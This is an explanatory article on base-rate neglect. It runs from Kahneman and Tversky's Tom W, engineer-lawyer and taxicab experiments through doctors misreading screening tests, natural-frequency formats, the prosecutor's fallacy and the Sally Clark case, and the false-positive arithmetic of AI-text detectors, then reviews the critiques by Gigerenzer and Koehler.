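# Base-rate neglect: from the Tom W and taxicab problems to judging AI claims

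## What did the Tom W and taxicab experiments find?

Base-rate neglect, or the base-rate fallacy, is the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is in the relevant group (its base rate) once one has information about the particular case. Psychologists call evidence about the particular case, such as a personality sketch or a witness report, individuating information. If 7% of graduate students study computer science, a guess about one student's field should start from that 7% base rate, even if he sounds a lot like a programmer.

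In 1955, Meehl and Rosen complained that diagnosticians in clinical psychology overlooked base rates, but they ran no experiments. Kahneman and Tversky, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, first tested the idea in the laboratory in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They invented both of the problems that textbooks still use, one about a graduate student called Tom W and the other about a taxicab in a hit-and-run accident. Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the tendency to neglect base rates is and whether it is always a mistake. Forecasters now cite base rates when they argue about the risks and timing of advanced AI.

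### Bayes' rule

To say that people neglect base rates, one needs a standard for how much weight a base rate deserves. The standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3):

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds; statisticians often call a base rate "the prior". The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the two are combined.

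Suppose a quarter of the guests at a party are lawyers, so the odds that any one guest is a lawyer are 1 to 3. One guest is wearing a suit, and lawyers at this party are six times as likely as the others to wear one. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 6 gives 6 to 3, which is a probability of two thirds. If lawyers and non-lawyers were equally likely to wear suits, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at a quarter. So the weaker the evidence, the closer one should stay to the base rate. Base-rate neglect means ignoring a known base rate or giving it much less weight than this rule requires.

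### Tom W

Tom W is an imaginary student whom Kahneman and Tversky described as intelligent but not truly creative. He likes order and tidy systems, writes dull prose with the occasional corny pun or flash of science fiction, and has little sympathy for other people.

One group of 69 people estimated, without seeing the sketch, what percentage of first-year American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom W was to be studying them now. This group was also told that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests (in which a person interprets ambiguous material such as inkblots).

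| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
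| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The last two columns, similarity and judged likelihood, correlated .97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Judged likelihood correlated −.65 with the estimated base rates. That correlation is negative because the sketch happens to fit some small fields and clash with the two largest, not because people treat smaller fields as more likely.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge how probable an outcome is by how closely the case resembles a typical example of it, which they call representativeness. Their essay in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a collection they edited with Paul Slovic, illustrates why this leaves out the base rate. Steve may be a librarian or a farmer. There are far more farmers than librarians, which affects how likely he is to be either but not how much he resembles a librarian, so anyone who judges the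 probability by resemblance will overlook it.

More than 95% of the students ranked computer science above humanities and education, against prior odds of about 3 to 1 the other way. Bayes' rule would also put computer science ahead if the sketch were accurate and fitted computer scientists more than three times as often as humanities and education students. But the students had little faith in this kind of evidence. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them how often a first guess among the nine fields would be correct, their median answer was 23% for guesses from projective tests, compared with 53% for guesses from high-school seniors' own reports of their interests and plans. Always guessing "humanities and education" without using the sketch would be right 20% of the time, on the estimates in the table. So the students ranked the nine fields by a kind of evidence that they thought was almost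 useless.

The students were also reluctant to doubt the sketch. An earlier version of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, with the same title (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), reported a further question. The students learned that Tom W was in fact training to teach handicapped children and had to explain how his personality fitted his choice. Only 24% mentioned the obvious explanation, that the sketch might be wrong. Most of the rest based their explanation on something in the sketch, such as Tom's deep moral sense, or guessed that he needed to deal with inferiors.

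This isn't quite proof, since a type of test can be poor on average and still occasionally produce a telling sketch. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by testing how rankings changed when the evidence was worse. Kahneman and Tversky gave people five sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a school counselor, and asked which field each boy had ended up in. They told 55 participants that students like them got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another 50 that the figure was 27%. Under Bayes' rule, the second group should have relied more on the base rates. Its members did take in the lower figure, since their average confidence in their first choices was .56, compared with .70 in the first group. But their rankings were no closer to the base rates. The average correlation was .16 in the second group and .13 in the first, a difference well within chance.

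After the five sketches, the participants ranked the fields for a sixth case, "Don", knowing only that he was now a graduate student. These rankings correlated .74 with the base rates. The participants knew roughly how common the fields were, and they used that knowledge when they had no other information.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the Tom W problem, participants had to supply the base rates from their own general knowledge, and nobody can say what the correct likelihood ratio for the sketch is. Kahneman and Tversky resolved both issues in a second study.

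They gave 85 people five short descriptions of men and said these had been picked at random from 100 that psychologists had written after interviewing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative father of four with no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. For each man, half the participants gave the probability that he was an engineer, and the other half gave the probability that he was a lawyer. Which question they answered made no difference to the results. Participants could earn a bonus if their answers were close to those of an expert panel.

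The clever part of the design is that one can work out the correct effect of the base rate without knowing how strong any of the descriptions is. Call the likelihood ratio for Jack's description R. In the group with 70 engineers, the posterior odds that Jack is an engineer should be 7/3 × R. In the group with 30, they should be 3/7 × R. Divide the first by the second and R drops out:

(7/3) ÷ (3/7) = 49/9 ≈ 5.44

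The two groups' odds should differ by a factor of 5.44 for every description, strong or weak. If the low-engineer group says 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the high-engineer group should say about 84% (odds of 5.44 to 1).

The actual averages were 50% and 55%. Those figures pool all five descriptions, so 84% isn't the exact target for them, because under Bayes' rule a man rated 90% in one group should rise only to 98% in the other. But when each description was taken separately, every median was still closer to "no difference between the groups" than to the value that Bayes' rule requires. The small gap was statistically significant, so the participants gave the base rate very little weight but did not ignore it completely.

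The most striking case is Dick, one of the five men. He is 30, married without children, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the right answers are the base rates, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The median answer was 50% in both groups, yet the same people correctly answered 30% and 70% when they judged a man about whom they had no description. Later experiments with uninformative descriptions did not all reproduce this result. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) noted in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that in most of them people underweighted the base rate rather than ignoring it, and in one people relied on it entirely.

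### The taxicab problem

Representativeness explains Tom W and Jack well, because both problems invite a comparison with a stereotype, but the taxicab problem has no stereotype. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses a version in which 85% of the cabs in a city are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says that it was Green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he identifies each color correctly about 80% of the time and confuses it with the other about 20%. Participants are asked to estimate the chances that the cab was Green.

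The prior odds for Green are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20, or 4, because the witness is four times as likely to say "Green" of a Green cab as of a Blue one. So:

15/85 × 4 = 60/85 = 12/17

Odds of 12 to 17 are a probability of 12/29, or 41%. This assumes that every cab was equally likely to have been in the accident. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but would also call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green. So 17 of his 29 "Green" reports would be wrong, because there are so many more Blue cabs than Green ones.

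Bar-Hillel gave the taxicab problem to 52 people. Of these, 36% answered 80%, which was also the median, and only about 10% came close to the correct answer of 41%. Two other studies brought the total to 147 people, and 80% was again both the median and the most common answer. This result held across many changes to the problem, tried on about 350 people. The changes included putting the witness before the base rate, swapping the colors, asking for the chance that the witness was wrong, and replacing the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs".

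When this witness says "Green", he is right 41% of the time. He is right about 96% of the time when he says "Blue", and he says "Blue" so much more often that his overall accuracy is 80%. It is tempting to give 80% as the chance that he is right, but that figure is his accuracy over all cabs, and we already know that he said "Green".

As with Don, people use the base rate when it is all they have. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the witness from the problem, almost everyone gave the base rate as the answer. People can also combine two uncertain sources. Bar-Hillel tried a version in which a witness who was 80% reliable said "Green" and another who was 70% reliable said "Blue". Of 27 people, all but one answered between 50% and 60%, and 14 said exactly 55%, halfway between what each witness alone would suggest. Averaging is the wrong method, and it still leaves out the base rate, but they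 were clearly using both witnesses.

### Causal base rates

Bar-Hillel argued that people combine the reports of two witnesses but leave out the base rate because they think they should. On this account, people rank information by how relevant it seems. If one item seems more relevant than another, they use it and ignore the other, and they combine items only when they seem equally relevant. Lyon and Slovic had produced some direct evidence for this in 1976, when they offered people reasoned arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument, that both mattered, was one of the options.

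Information seems to feel relevant when it is about the specific case or when it appears to say something about causes. In the taxicab problem, the witness saw the cab in question, whereas the 85% is about cabs in general. Another of Bar-Hillel's problems shows why she needed the second condition. It states that 80% of young adults are married and 20% are single, and that the suicide rate is three times as high among the single, then asks what percentage of suicides are by single people. Both facts are about populations, so neither is more specific than the other. The correct answer is 43%, but 16 of the 37 respondents said 75%, the figure one gets from the threefold difference alone. The difference in suicide rates suggests something about the lives of single people, while the fact that most people are married explains nothing about suicide and so looks like a mere statistic. The published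 article, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), combines the two ideas by proposing that a causal reading makes a general statistic feel like information about the individual members of the group.

If the account is right, people should use a base rate when it is made to seem more relevant, or when the competing information is made to seem less relevant. Bar-Hillel tried both changes and kept the numbers of the cab problem, so the right answer was still 41%.

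To make the base rate seem more relevant, she replaced the cabs with two motors at a water-pumping station. Motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right 80% of the time identifies B as the cause. The base rate is now a fact about each motor, and it suggests that A is in worse shape. Among 39 people, the median estimate of the probability that B was responsible was 40%, and over 60% gave answers between the 15% base rate and the device's 80% accuracy. To make the competing evidence seem less relevant, she went back to the cabs but removed the eyewitness. The injured pedestrian did not see the cab's color and remembers only the sound of an intercom. Intercoms are installed in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. Among 35 people, the median answer was 48%.

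The results support the claim that the story affects whether people use the base rate at all. I don't think they show that people do Bayesian reasoning once the story is right, and Bar-Hillel did not claim this. The answers were scattered and followed no single method, so a median of 40% can fall near the Bayesian answer of 41% by chance. Across the seven versions of these two problems, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, even though the motor-type versions differed only in their cover stories. The most common answer over all seven versions together was still 80%.

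Tversky and Kahneman centered their own account on the causal half of this idea. They called a base rate causal if it suggests a factor that would make any particular case more likely to turn out one way, and incidental if it doesn't. Their best evidence came from experiments by Ajzen in 1977, in which people read a short description of a student's ability and judged whether the student had passed an exam at Yale. Some participants learned that 75% of the class had passed, or that 75% had failed, which suggests an easy or a hard exam. Others learned that a researcher had deliberately picked a sample in which 75% had passed or failed, which gave no information about the exam's difficulty. Going from the low pass rate to the high one raised the judged chance of success by 34 percentage points when the base rate was causal and by 12 when it was incidental.

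Tversky and Kahneman also rewrote the cab problem (with the colors the other way around, so that the witness says "Blue"). The two companies are now about the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. Readers can easily infer that Green's drivers are reckless. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the correct answer is still 41%. Participants' answers varied a lot, with a median of 60%. The blog post *Implicit assumptions in the Tversky/Kahneman example of the blue and green taxicabs* quotes a later passage in which Kahneman described the average judgment in this version as "not too far from the Bayesian solution". That seems generous for the 1981 result, since 60% is about halfway between the correct answer and the 80% that people give when they ignore the base rate entirely.

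## Why is a positive result so often misread, and what helps?

A medical test poses the same problem as the witness in the taxicab case. Its hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it flags. For the witness who reported a Green cab, these rates were 80% and 20%. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease, which depends on both rates and on how common the disease is.

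### Doctors and the 95% answer

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues told doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked the doctors how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms.

Among 1,000 people tested, one has the disease and will test positive, assuming that the test never misses a case (the question gave no hit rate). About 50 of the 999 healthy people will test positive too. So the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that only 18% of the doctors gave this answer, while 45% answered 95%.

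The 95% presumably comes from subtracting 5% from 100%, which gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative. Someone who gives it as the answer is reasoning that because only 5% of healthy people test positive, only 5% of people who test positive are healthy. The two statements sound alike, but the first 5% is a share of the 999 healthy people, while the second is a share of the 51 people who test positive.

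In 2014, Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 doctors, other hospital staff and medical students. Fourteen (23%) answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer was again 95%, which 27 people (44%) gave, according to a passage quoted in Greenspun's blog post *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2015). Both percentages were almost the same as 36 years earlier.

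In Eddy's 1982 mammography problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who have routine screening have breast cancer. The mammogram flags 80% of the women with cancer (the hit rate) and 9.6% of the women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. He thought they had confused the chance of a positive result given cancer, which is 80%, with the chance of cancer given a positive result.

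### When doctors don't know the base rate

Doctors are given the base rate in these quizzes, but in a clinic they have to estimate it. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them physicians. The researchers described four patients and asked how likely each was to have a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They also calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's answers. The table gives the median answers, with the figures from medical research in brackets.

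| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9 (9) |

The practitioners' estimates were already far too high before they had any test result. For the urinary infection, the median likelihood ratio was exactly right, so the error came from the starting estimate. The same is largely true of breast cancer. If the practitioners had started from the correct base rate, about 0.25%, but still overrated the mammogram by using a ratio of 44, they would have reached about 10%, just above the correct range. If they had kept their 5% starting estimate but used a correct ratio, they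 would have reached between 41% and 63%. For cardiac ischemia, they also treated the stress test, which is weak evidence, as strong evidence.

Strictly speaking, this isn't base-rate neglect, because people can't neglect a base rate they don't know. But Morgan and colleagues also gave the same practitioners a version of the Casscells question, which states the base rate and a hit rate of 100%, and their median answer was still 95%. So the practitioners didn't know the base rates, and they also neglected a base rate when they were given one. Telling them the correct base rates would have fixed only the first problem.

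The high starting estimates are partly excusable, because about half of the practitioners were still in residency and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients are more often seriously ill. But 78% said they would treat the heart patient after a positive stress test, even though her actual chance of having the disease was at most 11%. The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, the median estimate for breast cancer before testing was 10%, against a true figure of 0.2%.

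### Natural frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that much of the difficulty lies in the percentages. They rewrote Eddy's problem as counts of women:

- 10 out of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer.
- 8 of these 10 test positive.
- 95 of the 990 women without breast cancer also test positive.

So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is about 8%. With percentages, the same answer takes more work:

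(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

To work from the percentages, a reader has to subtract 1% from 100% to find the share of women without cancer, multiply twice, add and then divide. The counts already include the results of the subtraction and multiplications, so the reader only has to add 8 and 95, and divide if a percentage is needed.

The calculation also leaves out the base rate of 10 in 1,000, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients. To work out the chance that a new patient with a certain symptom has the disease, she can ignore the base rate and remember only how many people with that symptom had the disease and how many didn't.

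Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies, and they must all come from one imagined population. "800 of 1,000 women with cancer" and "96 of 1,000 women without cancer" are also counts, but they are percentages written differently, and the reader still has to combine them with the base rate. When Lewis and Keren compared the two kinds of count in 1999, 30% of people solved the problem with counts from one population and 4% with the other kind, as Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014) recount in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*.

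Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested their idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, using 15 problems that included the mammogram and taxicab problems. The students wrote down their working, and an answer counted as correct only if both the method and the number were right. On average, they got 46% right with natural frequencies and 16% with percentages.

The students' working also shows that not every wrong answer comes from base-rate neglect. Of 433 answers to the standard percentage versions, 67 repeated the hit rate. Another 39 came from multiplying the base rate by the hit rate and stopping there, which gives 0.8% for the mammogram problem. Those students used the base rate but left out the false positives.

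Natural frequencies help doctors too. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians about a screening test for colon cancer, as Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) describe in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. The base rate was 0.3%, the hit rate 50% and the false-positive rate 3%, so about 1 in 20 people who test positive has cancer. Only one of the 24 physicians who got percentages came close to this answer, while 16 of the 24 who got natural frequencies found it.

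Later results are less impressive. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, covering two decades of studies, in which people solved 24% of problems with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages. The format makes a large difference, but people still get about three quarters of the problems wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who failed had turned the counts back into percentages and then got stuck on the harder calculation. The researchers suspect that school is partly responsible, since German students spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities.

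### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people learned how often things went together by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the 19th century. On their account, the mind should therefore handle counts well and percentages poorly, just as a pocket calculator can't process Roman numerals.

The rival explanation is that natural frequencies help because they show clearly how the groups fit inside one another. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are among the 103 who tested positive, who are among the 1,000. Barbey and Sloman, in *Base-rate respect* (2007), argue that people can reason well about such nested sets in general, and that counts are only one good way of showing them. On their account, people neglect base rates when they answer by association instead of picturing the sets.

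Both explanations predict that counts from a single population will help and that "800 of 1,000" will not, so most of the classic experiments can't separate them. An experiment can do so by keeping the nested structure but describing chances instead of people, as in "8 chances out of 103". Girotto and Gonzalez found that chances worked about as well as counts of people, which favors the nested-sets explanation. Later experiments found that chances were somewhat harder than counts, and that people who read the chances as counts did better than people who read them as probabilities.

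A second way to compare the two accounts is to see who benefits from natural frequencies. If the mind handles counts automatically, people who are good at math or think carefully should have little advantage. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer used this reasoning in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* and found that people with higher general intelligence and a more reflective style did better with natural frequencies. Johnson and Tubau list seven studies of whether numeracy (skill with numbers) or education matters when people work with natural frequencies. It did in all seven, although in two of them only in one experiment or with one version of the text.

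The number of steps seems to matter whether people get percentages or natural frequencies. Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave people percentages arranged so that one subtraction produced the answer, such as 100% − 92% = 8%. Nearly 80% of the more numerate participants and about 60% of the less numerate ones got it right. When natural frequencies required more than one operation, performance dropped sharply, even if the operations were simple additions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the mind is unsuited to percentages.

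The dispute isn't over. A 2015 review, *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, firmly supports the evolutionary account. But the nested-sets account seems to fit the findings on ability and on simple percentages better, and it doesn't require a claim about prehistory that nobody can test directly.

Wording may matter as much as either theory suggests format does. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments on medical screening problems with 4,909 adults. One problem concerned a prenatal test for Down syndrome. The usual text says that "12 of every 15 such women" will test positive and then gives a second figure of 799 out of 9,985. The improved text says who the 15 women are and introduces the 799 with "In addition to those 12 women", which makes it clear that the two numbers should be added. Natural frequencies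 led to more correct answers than single-event probabilities only when they had the improved wording. In an earlier study of Down syndrome screening that used the usual wording, no midwife found the answer.

### Training and pictures

Few patients will receive their results as well-worded counts, so it would help if people could convert probabilities into counts themselves. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people to draw frequency trees, which split an imagined population first into people with and without the disease and then into positive and negative results. Johnson and Tubau describe the benefits as substantial and lasting. Hoffrage and colleagues found that a short lesson also helps with harder problems. They taught medical students to use natural frequencies on problems with one test and two possible results. The students then solved 81% of problems with two tests, and 40% of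 problems in which one test had three possible results.

The evidence on pictures is mixed. An icon array is a grid of, say, 1,000 small figures, colored to show who is ill and who tests positive. Brase found that icons improved answers even when people already had natural frequencies, but that a Venn diagram of overlapping circles did not. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues also found that visual aids helped, mostly for people with low numeracy. Another group tried several kinds of picture and found no benefit. An icon array is probably worth adding for a patient who struggles with numbers, but the evidence for natural frequencies is much stronger.

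### The prosecutor's fallacy

Doctors who answer 95% confuse the chance that a healthy person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is healthy. In 1987, Thompson and Schumann named the same mistake in court the prosecutor's fallacy. It means confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

Suppose a suspect matches a trace from a crime scene, and only 1 person in 100,000 would match by chance. If a million other people could have left the trace, about 10 of them would match too. With no other evidence, the suspect is one of about 11 people who match, so the chance that he left the trace is about 9%. A prosecutor might wrongly tell the jury that, because chance matches are so rare, the chance that someone else left it is only 1 in 100,000.

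The defense would also be wrong to call the match worthless because it leaves 10 other possible sources. The match raised the odds that the suspect left the trace from 1:1,000,000 to 1:10. A second, independent piece of evidence that is 100 times as likely if he left the trace as if he didn't would raise the odds to 10:1, a probability of 91%.

In the best-known case, an English jury convicted Sally Clark in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The pediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden unexplained deaths of infants) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Given that both children were dead, the jury needed to know which of two very rare events was more likely, two cot deaths or a mother murdering two babies. Meadow's figure covered only the first, but it is easily mistaken for the chance that she was innocent. The figure was also wrong, because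 Meadow had squared the chance of one cot death, 1 in 8,543, as if the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to a possible infection in the second child.

### AI-text detectors

Teachers face the same calculation when they use software to detect AI-written essays. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a university runs 10,000 essays through it.

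| Share of essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The detector is the same in every row, but about half of its flags are false when few students use AI, and almost none are when half of them do. In that last case, though, it misses 500 AI essays, so about 9% of the essays it doesn't flag are by AI.

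A hospital can look up how common breast cancer is at a given age, but a teacher can only guess which row of the table applies. The false-positive rate can also vary between groups of writers. If it were 5% for students writing in a second language, and AI wrote 10% of their essays, a flag would be correct about 67% of the time, compared with 91% at the lower rate.

A teacher who checks only essays that already look suspicious starts with a higher base rate, just as a doctor does when testing patients with symptoms rather than people who come for screening. A flag on one of these essays is therefore more likely to be right. But if the teacher became suspicious because the prose was unusually smooth, and the detector also responds to smooth prose, the suspicion and the flag are partly the same evidence. Multiplying them as if they were independent would repeat Meadow's mistake.

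## Do people really neglect base rates?

Calling 80% a mistake in the taxicab problem assumes that 41% is the right answer. Gigerenzer, who later promoted natural frequencies, thought psychologists were much too sure of this. He argued that the famous problems leave out facts a good statistician would ask about, and that Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of the errors was too vague to test.

### Is 41% the right answer?

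The most sweeping of these objections, which Gigerenzer set out in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), is about what probability means. Frequentist statisticians define a probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. One of them, Richard von Mises, wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". The taxicab problem is about one cab and the Casscells question is about one patient, so on this view no answer to either can violate the laws of probability.

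That is correct about frequentism, but it doesn't justify the answers. A doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient in front of her, and how often patients like this one turn out to be ill surely matters to that decision. If she treats everyone who tests positive in the Casscells question, about 50 of every 51 people she treats will be healthy, which is a frequency that a frequentist can accept.

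The point about random sampling is stronger. That 30 of the 100 people were engineers is evidence about Jack's profession only if his description was drawn at random from that hundred. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that it was, but they had made Jack up, and such a stereotyped sketch may have made participants suspicious. In real life, too, people seldom guess the profession of someone chosen at random. Gigerenzer's example is a television show in which a panel guesses each guest's profession. Panelists who started from the national share of each profession would do badly, because the producers choose the guests.

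Patients don't arrive at random either, since most see a doctor because they have symptoms. Suppose a doctor answering the Casscells question starts by giving the person a 50% chance of having the disease. A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the odds of disease become 20 to 1, or about 95%. The most common wrong answer is therefore correct under Bayes' rule for a different prior, and Gigerenzer notes that a prior can draw on much more than one stated base rate. But the doctors were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, so it is hard to see why any of them would start at 50% for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000.

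Birnbaum argued in 1983 that solving the taxicab problem first requires a theory of how the witness decides what to report, as Gigerenzer (1996) recounts in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. Suppose the court tested the witness on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and he identified 80% of each correctly. On the street he knows that most cabs are Blue, so if he wants to make as few mistakes as possible, he should say "Green" only when he is quite sure. In the simplest standard model of such decisions, he would now call about 43% of Green cabs Green, but only about 3% of Blue ones. This raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 14, and the chance that the cab was Green from 41% to 71%.

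So the 41% answer depends on the assumption that the witness was no more cautious on the night than in the test. That's a natural assumption, because the problem gives only one set of accuracy figures. Few of the people who answered 80% can have modeled the witness's caution, and more likely they just repeated his accuracy.

Gigerenzer objects that "representativeness" is too vague because it labels the errors without explaining how people make them. Psychologists can attribute underweighting of the base rate to representativeness, and overweighting to people "anchoring" on the base rate and adjusting too little, so the two labels together fit almost any result. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness without defining it in advance, as they had done with the similarity rankings for Tom W. That makes the idea testable in his case, but it doesn't predict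 when people will stop relying on similarity and use the base rate.

### Drawing the sketches from an urn

If people ignore base rates because they doubt the sampling, they should use them once they have seen it for themselves. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, tested this with the engineer–lawyer problem on 97 students at the University of Constance. About half the students got the usual questionnaire, which merely stated that the descriptions came from a random draw. The others saw ten sheets of paper, three with an E for engineer on them and seven with an L for lawyer, or the reverse. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the student drew one and read the description on it. (All ten sheets in an urn carried the same description, so that every student would judge the same six men, but the students couldn't tell.)

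| | Read that the draw was random | Drew the sheet themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer with 30% engineers | 46.8% | 43.9% |
| Average answer with 70% engineers | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gap between the groups | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Average distance from Bayes' rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |

For the last row, the researchers took each answer from the 70% group and calculated what the same person should have said if 30% had been engineers. They then compared the average of these calculated answers with what the 30% group said.

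Drawing the sheets moved the answers from about 35% to about 63% of the way from complete neglect to Bayes' rule, a large effect for a change that added no numbers to the problem. The answers still missed Bayes' rule by 6.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the description, so Gigerenzer's later claim that drawing the sheets "made base-rate neglect disappear" is too strong. Only one of the six misses was statistically significant, but with about 24 people in a group, the tests could easily fail to detect a real miss of several points. For Dick, whose description was meant to be useless, the gap between the groups grew from 1 point to 18, when it should have been about 40.

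The same researchers also tried a soccer problem with the same mathematical structure, because they thought everyday experience had already taught people to think about soccer this way. They could not distinguish the students' answers to this problem from those given by Bayes' rule.

Dick's description has produced different results across experiments, even when participants were told, but not shown, that the draw was random. Gigerenzer collected these experiments and found gaps of zero to 37 points between the two groups. A fixed habit of ignoring base rates would not produce that range.

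### The 1996 exchange

Koehler (1996) wrote in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, a review of the literature, that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy." Koehler concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem gives them as frequencies, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual.

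Koehler also doubted that Bayes' rule is a fair test outside the laboratory, where base rates are often ambiguous or out of date and people have goals besides accuracy. Sometimes people can safely ignore the base rate because the other evidence already reflects it. For example, if a doctor has learned from years of local patients how often a certain rash turns out to be a disease, her estimate already reflects how rare the disease is in her town, and she shouldn't lower it again.

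The 1996 commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* called the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Two other commentators, Keren and Thijs, thought the controversy came down to whether to emphasize people's use of base rates or their neglect of them.

Kahneman and Tversky, replying to Gigerenzer in the same year, said that people underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them. This matches the small but significant effect of base rates in their own engineer–lawyer study. Koehler is right that neglect is rare if the word means ignoring the base rate completely. But if it also covers giving the base rate far too little weight, people can neglect base rates even when they almost always use them.

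Kahneman and Tversky also objected that putting problems in terms of frequencies doesn't cure every error. Gigerenzer answered that he had never said it did. In his view, counting the experiments in which people follow or break Bayes' rule settles very little, and psychologists should explain why the errors appear in some experiments and not in others. This seems the better question. His best answer is that natural frequencies need fewer steps of calculation. But that doesn't explain why drawing a sheet from an urn should help, because the students who drew had the same calculation to do as those who didn't.

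### Replications

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, proposed to repeat seven of the 1973 studies. Their paper is a registered report, which means reviewers assess the methods before the researchers collect data. The version under review used simulated data in place of real results, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

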